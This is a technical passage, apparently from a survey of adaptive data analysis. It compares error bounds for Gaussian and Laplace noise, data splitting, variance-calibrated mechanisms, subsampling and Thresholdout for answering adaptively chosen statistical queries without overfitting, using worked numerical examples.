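To get a number instead of an order of magnitude, Jung and colleagues put the Gaussian mechanism's noise and privacy bounds into their transfer theorem. With probability at least 1 − β, all k answers are within

α = √2·σ·erfc⁻¹(δ/k) + (e^ε − 1) + 6δ/β

of their population averages, where

ε = ρ + 2√( ρ ln(√(πρ)/δ) ) and ρ = k/(2n²σ²).

The first term is the noise. The function erfc⁻¹ is the inverse of the complementary error function, and a normal variable falls more than √2·erfc⁻¹(p) standard deviations from its mean with probability p. The last term is the slack c + 2d from the transfer theorem, with c = d = 2δ/β. Sample accuracy is allowed to fail with probability δ, and this choice of c and d makes the two failure probabilities add up to β.

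The best bound is the minimum over σ and δ. The mechanism uses σ when it draws the noise, but δ appears only in the analysis, so the analyst can choose δ afterwards to make the bound as small as possible.

This example again uses n = 1,000,000 data points, k = 10,000 adaptive queries and β = 0.05. The table fixes δ at 10⁻⁵, so the slack is 0.0012 in every row.

| σ | Noise term | Overfitting term | Guaranteed error |
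|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.552 | 0.559 |
| 0.003 | 0.018 | 0.146 | 0.166 |
| 0.0085 | 0.052 | 0.046 | 0.099 |
| 0.02 | 0.122 | 0.018 | 0.142 |

At σ = 0.001, the answers stay within 0.6 percentage points of the sample averages, but the guarantee on their accuracy for the population is too weak to be useful. Minimising the guaranteed error over both σ and δ gives σ ≈ 0.0082 and δ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵, where the guaranteed error is 0.096.

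This figure is larger than necessary because the formula for ε overstates the privacy loss and because c and d are set equal, which is not required. *Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2024) improves on both with a tighter conversion from concentrated differential privacy and a free choice of parameters. With the exact privacy loss of the Gaussian mechanism, and with c and d allowed to differ, the bound for the example falls to about 0.08, with σ close to 0.007.

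### Why the noise exceeds the sampling error

The average of a million values between 0 and 1 varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n) = 0.0005. A σ of 0.0085 is 17 times this bound. Noise about as large as the sampling error would obscure the chance deviation in any one answer, but more is needed against an adaptive analyst, who can combine slight evidence from thousands of answers.

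Write s for the standard deviation of the sampling error and w for that of the noise. Suppose an analyst who knows the population asks k − 1 independent queries and notes whether each noisy answer is too high or too low. When w is much larger than s, the noise usually decides the direction. The true deviation in that direction still averages about 0.8·s²/w, which is slightly above zero. The analyst then builds a final query that adds up all k − 1 deviations in the directions noted. To keep the final query's own sampling error at s, the analyst must divide the sum by √(k − 1). The final query therefore overfits by about

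0.8·√(k − 1)·s²/w.

The answers to 10,000 queries together give a clue about the data about 100 times as strong as one answer does, so the noise has to be large enough to hide the combined clue.

*A Minimax Theory for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Wang, Lei and Fienberg, 2016) proves that this attack is close to the worst possible when the answers are jointly normal. After k − 1 fixed queries, the bias of the last answer is at most √(k − 1)·s²/w, whichever query is chosen. The paper then sets the square of this bound equal to the noise variance w², which gives w² = √(k − 1)·s². The noise should therefore be about k^(1/4) times the sampling error, or 10 times for 10,000 queries. With this noise, the expected squared error of the last answer is at most (2√(k − 1) + 1)·s². In the example, this is a root-mean-square error of 0.007, far below the guaranteed 0.096.

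The guaranteed error is larger because it must hold for all 10,000 answers at once, in 95% of runs and for every population. Its noise term is about 6 standard deviations instead of one, and its overfitting term is about 15 times the bias bound of Wang and colleagues for the same noise. The best σ grows with the square root of the ratio of these factors, 15 to 6, so it rises by about a further 60%, from 10 times the sampling error to about 16 or 17 times.

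All these figures use the largest possible sampling error, which occurs for yes-or-no properties that half of the population has. For rarer properties, methods such as the one in *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) can scale the noise to each query's variance.

### The same calculation for Laplace noise

Laplace noise of scale b has the same bound on ρ as Gaussian noise with σ = b, so the overfitting term is the same and only the noise term differs. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the bound on the largest of k = 10,000 noise values is 6.1σ for Gaussian noise and b ln(k/δ) = 20.7b for Laplace noise, which is 3.4 times as large when σ = b.

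Reducing the scale cannot avoid this penalty, because less noise means more overfitting. The best compromise splits the penalty between the two terms, so the total error grows by a factor of roughly √3.4, or 1.8. The full calculation gives a similar factor. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the best Laplace scale is about 0.0047 and the guaranteed error is 0.187, compared with 0.099 for Gaussian noise. Minimising over δ reduces the two errors to about 0.17 and 0.096.

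The Laplace distribution's heavier tails thus lead to a smaller noise scale and a larger error in the answers. The error grows like k^(1/4), where k is the number of queries, so a 1.8-fold difference in error corresponds to about a tenfold difference in k.

### When noise beats data splitting

With a million data points, data splitting can answer about 1,800 adaptive queries with an error of at most 0.1 on every answer, with 95% probability. The Gaussian mechanism can answer about 11,600 under the same conditions, according to the formula of Jung and colleagues. The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the sample size n for data splitting and to n² for noisy answers, so data splitting can answer more queries when the sample is small.

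Jung and colleagues plot this comparison for samples of up to 1.6 million points. Their bound overtakes data splitting at a much smaller sample size than the best version of the monitor bound does. At reasonable sample sizes, their bound also improves on the monitor bound by more than the monitor bound improves on the original moment bound. Rogers and colleagues published a similar plot that includes their mutual-information bound.

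The table uses the same formulas as these plots, with an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence. The last column gives the approximate sample size above which each method answers more queries than data splitting.

| Method | Queries at n = 1,000,000 | Beats data splitting above |
|---|---|---|
| Data splitting | 1,800 | – |
| Gaussian noise, moment argument | 30 | 100 million |
| Laplace noise, resampling argument | 1,400 | 1.4 million |
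| Gaussian noise, monitor argument | 1,900 | 900,000 |
| Gaussian noise, resampling argument | 11,600 | 150,000 |
| Gaussian noise, mutual information | 21,000 | 85,000 |
| Gaussian noise, resampling with exact privacy loss | 23,000 | 70,000 |

The rows differ so much because the error grows like k^(1/4), so a small constant factor in the bound has a large effect on the number of queries allowed. The monitor argument multiplies the whole bound by 1.56, and the resampling argument does not. Removing this factor allows about 1.56⁴, or 6, times as many queries. All the Gaussian rows use the same kind of mechanism and noise, so these gains come from better proofs and from setting σ according to each proof.

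Even the best row requires a sample of about 70,000, and at that size either method can answer only about 160 queries. For a dataset of a few thousand points, data splitting gives a better worst-case guarantee, as long as there are few enough queries that each gets a useful number of points. The mutual-information row would be much worse at a higher confidence level.

### How tight the bounds are

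A large error bound could mean that the mechanism's error can actually be that large, or that the bound is looser than necessary. Rogers and colleagues tested this for the Gaussian mechanism by simulating an attack and comparing the error it caused with their bound on the root-mean-square error.

The attack is the vote on coin flips with k features, but the final classifier weights the votes. A feature that matches the label in a fraction a of the sample gets weight ln(a/(1 − a)), as in naive Bayes. Rogers and colleagues proved that when the first k answers are exact, no other final query has a larger root-mean-square error on data of this kind.

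They used n = 5,000, averaged over 100 runs, and for each k chose the noise level that minimises their bound. The bound was within a factor of 2.5 of the error the attack achieved, even for k = 50,000. At that k, the bound is about 0.63, which is worthless as a guarantee because always answering 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. But the attack must have produced an error of at least 0.25, so the mechanism does fail badly there.

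A better proof could therefore reduce this bound by at most a factor of 2.5. The comparison does not directly cover guarantees for 95% of runs, which need additional steps that may add slack. It also considers only the worst kind of analyst. Getting much smaller errors on ordinary work requires a method that responds to what the analyst does, such as Guess and Check, which tests proposed answers on held-out data.

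### Misjudging the number of queries

To choose σ, the mechanism's operator needs an estimate of k before the first query. The best σ grows only like k^(1/4), so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten changes σ by a factor of about 1.8.

Suppose the operator of the million-point sample plans for 10,000 queries and sets σ = 0.0082, but the analyst asks only 1,000. The guaranteed error is 0.061, but it would have been 0.052 with the right σ. If the operator plans for 1,000 queries with σ = 0.0046 and the analyst asks 10,000, the guaranteed error is 0.114 instead of 0.096. Either mistake increases the guaranteed error by slightly less than a fifth.

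Too high an estimate makes every answer noisier than necessary, and the operator can't recover the lost accuracy if the analyst stops early. If the estimate is too low, the early answers are unharmed, because the theorem also applies to the first 1,000 rounds on their own. After that, the operator must either refuse further queries or accept a weaker guarantee for the later ones. A privacy filter lets the operator continue, with more noise in the later answers.

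The same arithmetic is a reason not to plan for an extremely large k just to be safe. Planning for 10,000 times too many queries makes σ about ten times too large and the error about five times what it could have been.

### Clipping answers

Gaussian noise can produce impossible answers, such as a prevalence of −0.004. The clipped Gaussian mechanism of Marchant and Rubinstein replaces any answer below 0 with 0 and any answer above 1 with 1. Clipping is post-processing, so it leaves the privacy guarantee unchanged. It also never increases the error, because the population average lies between 0 and 1 and clipping can only move an answer closer to that average.

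Clipping biases answers near the ends of the range. With σ = 0.0085 and a sample average of 0.001, the clipped answer averages 0.0039, because clipping raises negative answers to 0. This bias is harmless in a single answer, but an analyst who adds up the clipped answers for 100 categories, each with a prevalence of 0.001, will get about 0.39 instead of 0.1. Adding the unclipped answers and clipping only the total avoids most of this bias, and the mechanism can release the unclipped answers without any additional privacy loss.

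### Data that accumulate

The theorems so far assume that the whole sample is available before the first query. In many projects, data arrive over time, and analysts do not want to wait for the last point or ignore later ones. Marchant and Rubinstein proved the first guarantees for this case. The analyst starts with n₀ points and may ask queries at any time while the sample grows to n. The mechanism answers each query using the t points available at that moment.

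Replacing one data point changes an average over t points by at most 1/t, so each answer with noise of standard deviation σₜ costs

1/(2σₜ²t²)

in concentrated differential privacy, and the costs add up as before. This leaves a choice of noise schedule. With constant noise, later answers are cheaper. If the sample grows from 300,000 to 900,000 points, a query at the end costs a ninth of what the same query costs at the start. Alternatively, the mechanism can keep the cost per answer constant by making σₜ proportional to 1/t. Answers at the end then have a third of the noise of those at the start, and the theorem gives a separate, tighter error bound for them.

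Their transfer theorem follows the resampling argument. If the answers at size t are within αₜ of their sample averages, with probability at least 1 − β for all answers together, then their population error is at most

αₜ + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d·n/n₀,

except with probability β/c + δ/d. The only new factor is the growth ratio n/n₀. It multiplies d, which is usually small, and an analyst can cancel it by dividing both d and δ by the same ratio. When the sample triples in size, this means a δ three times smaller, which raises ε by only about 7% in the running example.

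Marchant and Rubinstein compared their bound with three alternatives in an experiment where the sample tripled and the queries arrived in equal batches. One alternative was data splitting. The other two applied the static bound of Jung and colleagues, in its original and tightened forms, to fresh data for each batch. All methods had to keep the error within 0.1 with 95% probability. The new bound, used with constant noise, generally allowed the most queries, and their number grew quadratically with the final sample size. Marchant and Rubinstein acknowledge that this result is unsurprising for the batched settings, because the static bounds were not designed for growing data.

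For this comparison the analyst fixed the number of queries at each stage in advance. A second version of the guarantee uses a privacy filter and lets the analyst choose these numbers during the analysis.

### Counting rounds of adaptivity

Data splitting looks weak when every query needs its own block of data, but many analyses do not need so many blocks. Call an analysis r-round adaptive if its queries fall into r batches such that no query depends on answers from its own batch. One block of data is then enough for each batch. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error for all k queries is at most

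√( r·ln(2k/β) / (2n) )

with probability at least 1 − β. The vote on coin flips has 1,001 queries but only two rounds. Splitting its 1,000 data points into two halves guarantees an error of at most 10.3 percentage points, although the same attack on exact answers from the whole sample causes an error of 29 points.

For 10,000 queries and a million data points, splitting the data by round gives an error guarantee of 0.0036 for two rounds, compared with about 0.08 for Gaussian noise. Splitting remains better up to about 1,000 rounds. The analyst must know the number of rounds in advance, and the mechanism must be able to detect when each one begins.

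If the analysis is a computer program, software can bound the number of rounds. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) presents AdaptFun, a tool that examines the code without running it and builds a graph showing which variables depend on which others. Each variable has a weight, which is an upper limit on how many times the program computes it. AdaptFun then searches for the path that passes through the most queries without visiting any variable more times than its weight allows. The number of queries on that path is an upper bound on r.

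The bound was exact or close for most of 25 example programs. It can be too high when the program alternates between branches, because AdaptFun assumes every pass through a loop may take either branch. In one example this gave 1 + 2k rounds instead of the true 1 + k. Three programs with many nested loops took too long to analyse, so Liu and colleagues wrote a faster, less precise version of AdaptFun for them.

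AdaptFun uses the result to recommend a mechanism by comparing √k with r√(log k). It recommends data splitting if √k is much larger, Gaussian noise if √k is much smaller, and, if the two are close, Thresholdout, which consults a holdout set only when necessary.

Liu and colleagues measured the root-mean-square error of 17 programs under each mechanism. The table shows four of these programs, with their size parameters set to 1,000. Some programs use queries with a range wider than 0 to 1, so errors are comparable only within a row.

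| Program | No protection | Data splitting | Gaussian noise | Thresholdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-round classifier | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Logistic regression by gradient descent | 0.216 | 0.209 | 0.014 | 0.210 |
| Decision tree | 1.465 | 1.283 | 1.379 | 1.414 |
| Search for the best of several options | 2.045 | 1.396 | 3.415 | 1.287 |

The first two rows fit the theory. The classifier has two rounds, and splitting gives the smallest error. Gradient descent has many rounds, because each step depends on the one before, and Gaussian noise reduces its error by a factor of 15. But in the last row, the error is much larger with Gaussian noise than with no protection.

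Liu and colleagues found that their rule picked the best mechanism in most cases, but its mistakes can greatly increase the error. With the size parameters set to 10, it recommended Gaussian noise for a program that makes repeated queries. The noise raised the error from 0.75 without protection to 6.01, while Thresholdout would have given 1.89 and splitting 0.89.

Such mistakes happen partly because the rule ignores constants, as Liu and colleagues point out. The rule also relies on a general error bound for analyses with r rounds, of order r√(log k)/√n, which is weaker than the bound for splitting by round. For 10,000 queries, the two sides of the rule are equal at about 33 rounds, so the rule selects Gaussian noise for an analysis with 200 rounds. With a million data points, however, splitting by round guarantees an error of at most 0.036 for that analysis, less than half the best guarantee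 for Gaussian noise.

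## Matching the noise to the variance of the query

The noise scales in the previous section depend on the size of the sample and the number of queries, but not on what the analyst asks. A question about a common habit gets the same noise as one about a rare disease. If 1% of the population has the disease, the query equals 1 for those people and 0 for everyone else, and its standard deviation over the population is √(0.01 · 0.99), or about 0.1. The query's average over a million data points varies from sample to sample by only about 0.0001. The Gaussian noise for 10,000 adaptive queries had a standard deviation of 0.0085, which is 85 times as large and nearly as large as the 1% prevalence.

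Classical statistics does not have this problem, because Bernstein's inequality, a refinement of Hoeffding's, takes the variance of a query into account. For 10,000 queries fixed in advance and a million data points, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error of at most 0.0025 with 95% probability. Bernstein's inequality lowers this bound to 0.0005 if every query has a prevalence of 1%.

Differential privacy doesn't allow the same distinction, because its guarantee must hold for every possible replacement of a data point. Replacing a healthy person with a patient moves the sample average by 1/n, however rare the disease is. But two people drawn at random from the population differ on this query only about 2% of the time, so most random replacements leave the average unchanged. If a query has the same value for everyone, overfitting is impossible, but the range-based mechanism still adds the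 full amount of noise.

Queries with low variance, such as the error rate of an accurate classifier, are common. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* also mentions comparisons between two candidate predictors for the same problem, and individual features in data where most features are usually zero.

### Noise scaled to the variance in the sample

That paper, by Vitaly Feldman and Thomas Steinke, changes only the noise level of the Gaussian mechanism. For each query, the mechanism computes the variance s² of the query's values in the sample and adds normal noise with variance

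max( c·s², k/n² ), where c = √(k/(2 ln(2k)))/n.

With a million data points and 10,000 queries, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0024 for a property that half of the sample has and 0.0005 for one that 1% has. The floor k/n² corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.0001 and applies only to properties rarer than about 1 in 2,200.

The floor is necessary because the noise level depends on the data. Suppose exactly one person in the sample has some property. Without a floor, removing that person would reduce the variance and the noise to zero, and the answer would be exactly 0. Any other answer would then prove that the person is in the sample.

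Even with the floor, the mechanism's differential privacy parameter ε is too large for the transfer theorem to guarantee anything. Feldman and Steinke instead use average leave-one-out KL stability. This condition measures the average privacy loss, or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, between the distribution of answers on the full sample and the distribution after removing one data point, then averages it over all n choices of the removed point.

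The 1% query shows why the second average matters. Removing a point x moves the sample average by about (q(x) − q(S))/n, so with noise of variance c·s² the average privacy loss is about

(q(x) − q(S))² / (2c·s²·n²).

The numerator is 0.99² for a patient and 0.01² for a healthy person, so the fraction is nearly 10,000 times as large when a patient is removed. Differential privacy would use the patient's value for every query. But the numerator's average over the whole sample is the variance s², which cancels the s² in the denominator, so the fraction averages 1/(2cn²) for every query, however rare the property. The patient's value is 99 times this average, and the gap widens as the property becomes rarer.

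This would be a poor definition of privacy, because a mechanism could protect n − 1 people very well, expose the last one completely and still do well on average. But exposing one data point in a million hardly affects any sample average, so it does little harm to generalisation.

The costs of successive answers add up, even for adaptive queries, and the total limits the mutual information between the sample and the transcript. Feldman and Steinke use this limit to prove that

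E[ max over j of |a_j − q_j(P)| / max(τ·v_j, τ²) ] ≤ 4, where τ = √( √(2k ln(2k)) / n )

and v_j is the standard deviation of the j-th query over the population. In the example, τ is 0.021. If all the queries have a prevalence of 1%, the expected largest error is therefore at most 0.0084, compared with guaranteed errors of 0.08 to 0.1 from the range-based analysis.

The range-based figures hold in 95% of runs, while the new one is an expected value, so they are not quite comparable. Using Markov's inequality to get a bound that holds in 95% of runs multiplies the new figure by 20, which gives 0.17 and eliminates its advantage. The earlier mutual-information bound has the same weakness because it also relies on an average over runs. Feldman and Steinke left open whether a different analysis of the same mechanism could give a high-probability guarantee.

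### The stable median

An earlier, more complicated mechanism had such a guarantee. In *Generalization for Adaptively-chosen Estimators via Stable Median*, Feldman and Steinke (2017) divide the sample into groups of t points and compute the query's average in each group. They then use a differentially private algorithm to report an approximate median of the group averages.

Each data point belongs to one group, so replacing it changes only one group average. However far that average moves, the median's position among the other averages shifts by at most one place. The noise therefore has to hide a change of one place in the ranking, so the range of the query hardly matters.

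With high probability, every answer lies between the first and third quartiles of the distribution of the average of t fresh points. By Chebyshev's inequality, these quartiles are at most two standard deviations from the mean, so the error for a query with standard deviation v is at most 2v/√t, plus a small rounding term. Answering k queries this way requires a sample of about t·√k points, up to logarithmic factors. Splitting the data into a separate block for each query would require t·k points for similar accuracy.

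The method also works for statistics with no finite variance, such as averages of very heavy-tailed data, because the quartiles exist even when the variance does not. The query can be any statistic computed from t points. The answer describes how the statistic behaves on samples of size t, so it may be biased if the statistic improves with more data.

### Overfitting as a covariance

The ordinary Gaussian mechanism, with a fixed noise level and no grouping, also has a high-probability guarantee that depends on the query's variance. *Generalization in the Face of Adaptivity* (Shenfeld and Ligett, NeurIPS 2023) proves this, starting from the posterior argument of Jung and colleagues. It gives an exact formula for the difference between a query's posterior mean and its population average.

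For a data point x and a transcript π, let

K(x, π) = Pr[x | π] / Pr[x].

This ratio, a Bayes factor, measures how much more likely x is to be a random member of the sample once the analyst has seen the transcript. If the transcript reveals nothing, K equals 1 everywhere. Weighting each point of the population by K turns the population distribution into the posterior, so the posterior mean of a query q is the population average of K·q. The population average of K is 1, because the posterior probabilities add up to 1. Therefore

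posterior mean − q(P) = E[K·q] − E[K]·E[q] = Cov( q(X), K(X, π) ),

where X is a random point of the population.

A query overfits to the extent that it takes high values on the points earlier answers exposed. In the coin-flip example with exact answers, the final classifier is right on half the population, but its posterior mean is 79%. K therefore averages 0.79/0.5 = 1.58 over the points the classifier gets right and 0.42 over the rest.

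The size of a covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, so a query with standard deviation v overfits by at most v times the standard deviation of K. The worst such query reaches this limit. Pure differential privacy keeps K between e^(−ε) and e^ε at every data point, but by the covariance formula, keeping K close to 1 at typical points is enough to limit overfitting.

The formula also points to a second defence, in which the analyst asks queries that have little correlation with K. Shenfeld and Ligett suggest studying analysts who forget part of what they have learned. Their theorems still cover the worst-case analyst, who remembers everything and chooses the query most strongly correlated with K.

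### Pairwise concentration

To limit the variation of K, Shenfeld and Ligett refine concentrated differential privacy. In its usual form, each Gaussian answer with noise of standard deviation σ costs 1/(2n²σ²), which is the cost for the two most different data points. Their notion, pairwise concentration, replaces this single number with a function of the samples compared and the queries asked. If two samples differ only in that one contains x where the other contains y, the cost of k answers is

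φ(x, y) = Σ (q_j(x) − q_j(y))² / (2n²σ²),

with the sum running over all k queries. Two people who differ on none of the properties in question cost nothing.

The analyst picks later queries after seeing earlier answers, so φ depends on the transcript and is itself random. The definition therefore puts it inside the average:

E[ exp( t(Z − (t + 1)φ) ) ] ≤ 1 for every t ≥ −1,

where Z is the total privacy loss. For a constant φ and t ≥ 0, this is the definition of concentrated differential privacy. The proof that costs add up again takes one round at a time, as in the proof for privacy filters.

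For two random people from the population, the average of (q(x) − q(y))² is 2v², so the average privacy loss from k answers is kv²/(n²σ²). For queries with a prevalence of 1%, this is about one-fiftieth of the worst-case loss, k/(2n²σ²). The standard deviation of K is of order v√k/(nσ), up to logarithmic factors, and multiplying it by v gives an overfitting term of order v²√k/(nσ).

Setting this equal to the noise gives σ of order v·k^(1/4)/√n and an error of the same order. This is the earlier tuning rule with an extra factor of v. The proof also requires σ to be at least about √k/n, which matches the minimum in Feldman and Steinke's mechanism up to logarithmic factors. If σ were smaller, k answers that each differ by 1/n would have a combined shift of more than one standard deviation of the noise, and the transcript could expose individual data points.

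The result is a sample size that, up to logarithmic factors, is of order

max( w/α, v²/α² ) · √k,

where w is the width of the query's range, v² is an upper bound on its variance and α is the permitted error. The range-based analysis requires w²√k/α². Shenfeld and Ligett write Δ for w, σ² for v² and ε for α. Their guarantee holds with probability 1 − β, and β enters only through a logarithm.

### A property that 1% of the population has

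For a yes-or-no query with a prevalence of 1%, w is 1 and v² is 0.0099. The table gives the factor that multiplies √k in each sample size, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Permitted error α | Range-based, 1/α² | Variance-based, max(1/α, v²/α²) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 10-fold |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 100-fold |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 9,900 | 101-fold |

Answering 10,000 queries to within an error of 0.01 takes on the order of a million data points under the range-based analysis and 10,000 under the variance-based one.

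The saving at an error of 0.1 has little practical value, because always answering 0 would already be accurate to within 0.01. At an error of 0.1, the term w/α determines the sample size. The term v²/α² dominates once α falls below v², which for a rare property is nearly equal to its prevalence. An analyst who wants to learn anything about a rare property needs an error that small, and there the saving is close to its maximum of 1/v². Shenfeld and Ligett note that some dependence on the range is unavoidable, since even queries fixed in advance require it.

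These figures describe how the sample size scales, but they are too small to use as actual requirements. The overfitting bound in the proof has a constant of about 22, which matters a lot for samples of moderate size.

### Queries without a fixed range

The range-based theorems say nothing about unbounded queries unless someone first clips the values. Shenfeld and Ligett can do without clipping if the query is sub-Gaussian, which means that

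E[ exp( λ(q(X) − q(P)) ) ] ≤ exp(λ²v²/2) for every λ.

If each query's values have tails no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation v, then answering k adaptive queries to within error α requires a sample size of order v²√k/α², up to logarithmic factors, with no term for the range.

Suppose the queries concern normally distributed body measurements with a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, and the analyst wants every average to be accurate to within 1 centimetre. The factor multiplying √k is then 49. Clipping the values to an interval 120 centimetres wide would make the range-based theorem apply, but with a factor of 14,400.

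For rare yes-or-no properties, the theorem for bounded queries is the better choice. At a prevalence of 1%, the smallest v² that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is about 0.107, nearly 11 times the true variance, because the rare value 1 lies far from the mean. Incomes usually fail the condition because very large values are too common, but the stable median can still handle them.

### When the variance bound is wrong

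The operator of the Gaussian mechanism has to supply an upper bound on each query's variance before adding the noise. For a yes-or-no property, an upper limit on its prevalence is enough, and earlier studies may provide one. The first version of *Generalization in the Face of Adaptivity* (Shenfeld and Ligett, 2021), which also covered Laplace noise, notes that the guarantee scales with this known bound, not the actual variance. An operator who knows nothing about a query has to assume the largest possible variance and so loses the advantage of matching the noise to the variance.

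Different queries can have different bounds, each with its own noise level. Suppose the operator assumes a standard deviation of u_j for the j-th query when the true value is v_j. The error bound for answer i is then proportional to

v_i · ( u_i/v_i + √( average of v_j²/u_j² over all k queries ) ).

The first term in the brackets is the noise in the answer itself, and the second is the overfitting that all the answers together make possible. With correct values, each term equals 1.

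If the operator assumes a prevalence of 50% when it is really 1%, u_i/v_i is about 5, so that answer gets about five times the noise it needs, and the other answers become slightly safer. If the operator assumes 1% when the prevalence is really 50%, the answer gets too little noise and reveals more about the sample than planned. One such mistake among 10,000 queries raises the overfitting term by about 0.1%.

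Making the same mistake on every query is more serious. Whether the operator overestimates or underestimates the variances, the error bound becomes 2.6 times what it would have been with the correct values. The guarantee is still valid, though overly cautious, if the variances were overestimated, but if they were underestimated, the bound that really applies is about 13 times the error the operator promised. When in doubt, assuming too high a variance is therefore safer.

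Feldman and Steinke's variance-calibrated mechanism avoids the problem by measuring the variance in the sample. An adaptive analyst might find a query whose sample variance is misleading, but Feldman and Steinke prove that the chosen query's sample variance averages at most three times the larger of the true variance and τ². The drawback is again that the guarantee covers only the expected error.

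All these theorems also assume independent data points. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) shows that with correlated data, mechanisms that add noise can handle only about n adaptive queries instead of n², even if each query's sample average would be accurate had the query been fixed in advance.

### Subsampling instead of noise

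A mechanism can match its randomness to the variance without measuring the variance or knowing a bound on it. Blanc (2023), in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, answers each query q as follows:

1. Draw m points at random from the sample, with replacement.
2. Let each drawn point x cast a vote, which is 1 with probability q(x) and 0 otherwise.
3. Report the proportion of votes that are 1.

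The mechanism adds no noise to this proportion. It draws m points per query, where m is of order n/√k up to logarithms, or about 10,000 in the running example. If half of the sample has a property, the answer varies around the sample average with a standard deviation of 0.005. If 1% has it, the standard deviation is 0.001, the same as for Gaussian noise under the rule v·k^(1/4)/√n.

Blanc proves that, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within max(τ·√(p(1 − p)), τ²) of its population average p, for a sample of order

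√( k · ln(k/β) · ln(1/β) ) / τ².

For yes-or-no queries, this gives the same order of sample size as Shenfeld and Ligett's theorem, up to logarithmic factors. That sample size is smaller by logarithmic factors than the one the stable median needs, although the stable median can be more accurate for queries with very small variance. Voting can be less accurate for queries with values strictly between 0 and 1. If q is 0.5 for everyone, for example, its sample average is exactly right, but the votes are coin flips and add error.

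Differential privacy cannot explain why this mechanism works. Suppose only one person in the sample has a property. A single vote is then 1 with probability 1/n, but if we replace that person with someone who lacks the property, the vote is always 0. The definition therefore requires δ to be at least 1/n for each vote, whatever the value of ε. Blanc notes that parameters this weak would guarantee valid answers to only about n queries, although the mechanism can answer about n².

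The averaged form of stability gives a much better result, because a randomly removed point is the exceptional person with probability only 1/n. Blanc's final proof removes about half of the sample at random instead of a single point, which simplifies the calculation and strengthens the bound. It shows that the mutual information between the sample and all the votes is at most four times the total number of votes divided by n. This bounds the expected error, and an additional argument gives a bound that holds with high probability.

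The mechanism's protection comes from the random choice of data points and, for fractional values, the random votes. Carefully shaped noise is therefore only one way to limit what answers reveal. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that some randomness is still necessary against an analyst with unlimited computing power.

Subsampling also means that each answer in the example requires reading only about 1% of the data. An analyst can watch the votes arrive and stop early, for instance once a prevalence is clearly far from a suspected value. The guarantee depends on the total number of votes, so the analyst can use the leftover votes for another query.

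The same idea covers queries that return a category, where adding noise may make no sense. If each query reads a random subsample of w points and returns one of r possible values, a sample size of order w·√(kr) is enough to keep the bias low. Many algorithms already work on random subsamples, including stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. The theorem applies to them only if each step returns one of a small number of values, because a long enough output could list the points in the subsample.

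## Checking answers against a held-out sample to save noise

The mechanisms described so far add noise to every answer, including the many that would have been accurate without it. An analyst exploring a training set often needs to know only whether a result also holds on other data, and usually it does. A mechanism can therefore keep a second sample, the holdout, and use privacy budget only when the two samples disagree.

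### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues introduced such a mechanism, Thresholdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The analyst may study the training set freely but can access the holdout only through Thresholdout. The operator chooses a threshold T (such as 0.04), a noise scale b, and a budget B, the number of disagreements the mechanism will correct.

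1. Add Laplace noise of scale 2b to T. The result is the noisy threshold.
2. For each query, compute the average on the training set and the average on the holdout.
3. Draw fresh Laplace noise of scale 4b and add it to the noisy threshold. If the two averages differ by no more than this sum, report the training average.
4. Otherwise, report the holdout average plus Laplace noise of scale b, reduce the budget by one and draw a new noisy threshold.
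5. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

In step 3 the analyst receives a number already available from the training set, so they learn only that the holdout gives roughly the same value. Step 4 is the ordinary Laplace mechanism applied to the holdout. In both cases the answer is close to the holdout average, and differential privacy keeps the holdout average close to the population average, as in the transfer theorem.

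### Why only disagreements use up the budget

One draw of threshold noise protects the holdout across all ten thousand agreements, so the agreements don't each leak a small piece of information about it.

Two neighbouring holdouts S and S′ each contain n points and differ in one of them. In a run of agreements that ends in one disagreement, replacing S with S′ changes each difference between the training and holdout averages by at most 1/n.

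- Raise the noisy threshold by 1/n. Every query that agreed on S then agrees on S′ as well, no matter how many there were. Shifting Laplace noise of scale 2b by 1/n changes its density by a factor of at most exp(1/(2bn)).
- The final query must still disagree. Its difference may have shrunk by 1/n and the threshold is now 1/n higher, so lower the fresh noise for this query by 2/n. That noise has scale 4b, so the factor is again at most exp(1/(2bn)).

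The whole run therefore costs 1/(bn), however long it was. Reporting the holdout average with noise of scale b costs another 1/(bn). With B disagreements, Thresholdout is ε-differentially private with

ε = 2B/(bn).

For δ > 0, advanced composition gives a total of √(32B ln(2/δ))/(bn), which grows only as √B. Neither formula includes the number of queries. This argument is the sparse vector technique, the same private test that Steinke and Ullman used to find the answers with the largest errors.

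The number of queries, m, affects accuracy because the noise has to stay small in all m comparisons. To keep every error below α with probability 1 − β, Dwork and colleagues set T = 3α/4 and b = α/(96 ln(4m/β)). The guarantee holds until B queries have had training averages more than α/2 from the population average. The required holdout size, n, grows like log m, so m can be exponential in n as long as B grows more slowly than n².

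The theorem's constants are poor, however. For α = 0.1, β = 0.05 and B = 10, it requires about 21 million holdout points to cover 10,000 queries, more than three times the 6.4 million that data splitting needs. For a million queries, Thresholdout needs far fewer points than data splitting, 28 million compared with 875 million.

An analyst can make the budget last longer with a one-sided version that reacts only when a result looks too good on the training set. Dwork and colleagues also describe SparseValidate, which answers any yes-or-no question about the holdout, such as whether a model fitted there resembles the one fitted on the training set. It gives at most B "yes" answers, so m questions can produce at most mᴮ sequences of answers, and a union bound over these sequences protects against overfitting without any noise.

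### A classifier built from nothing

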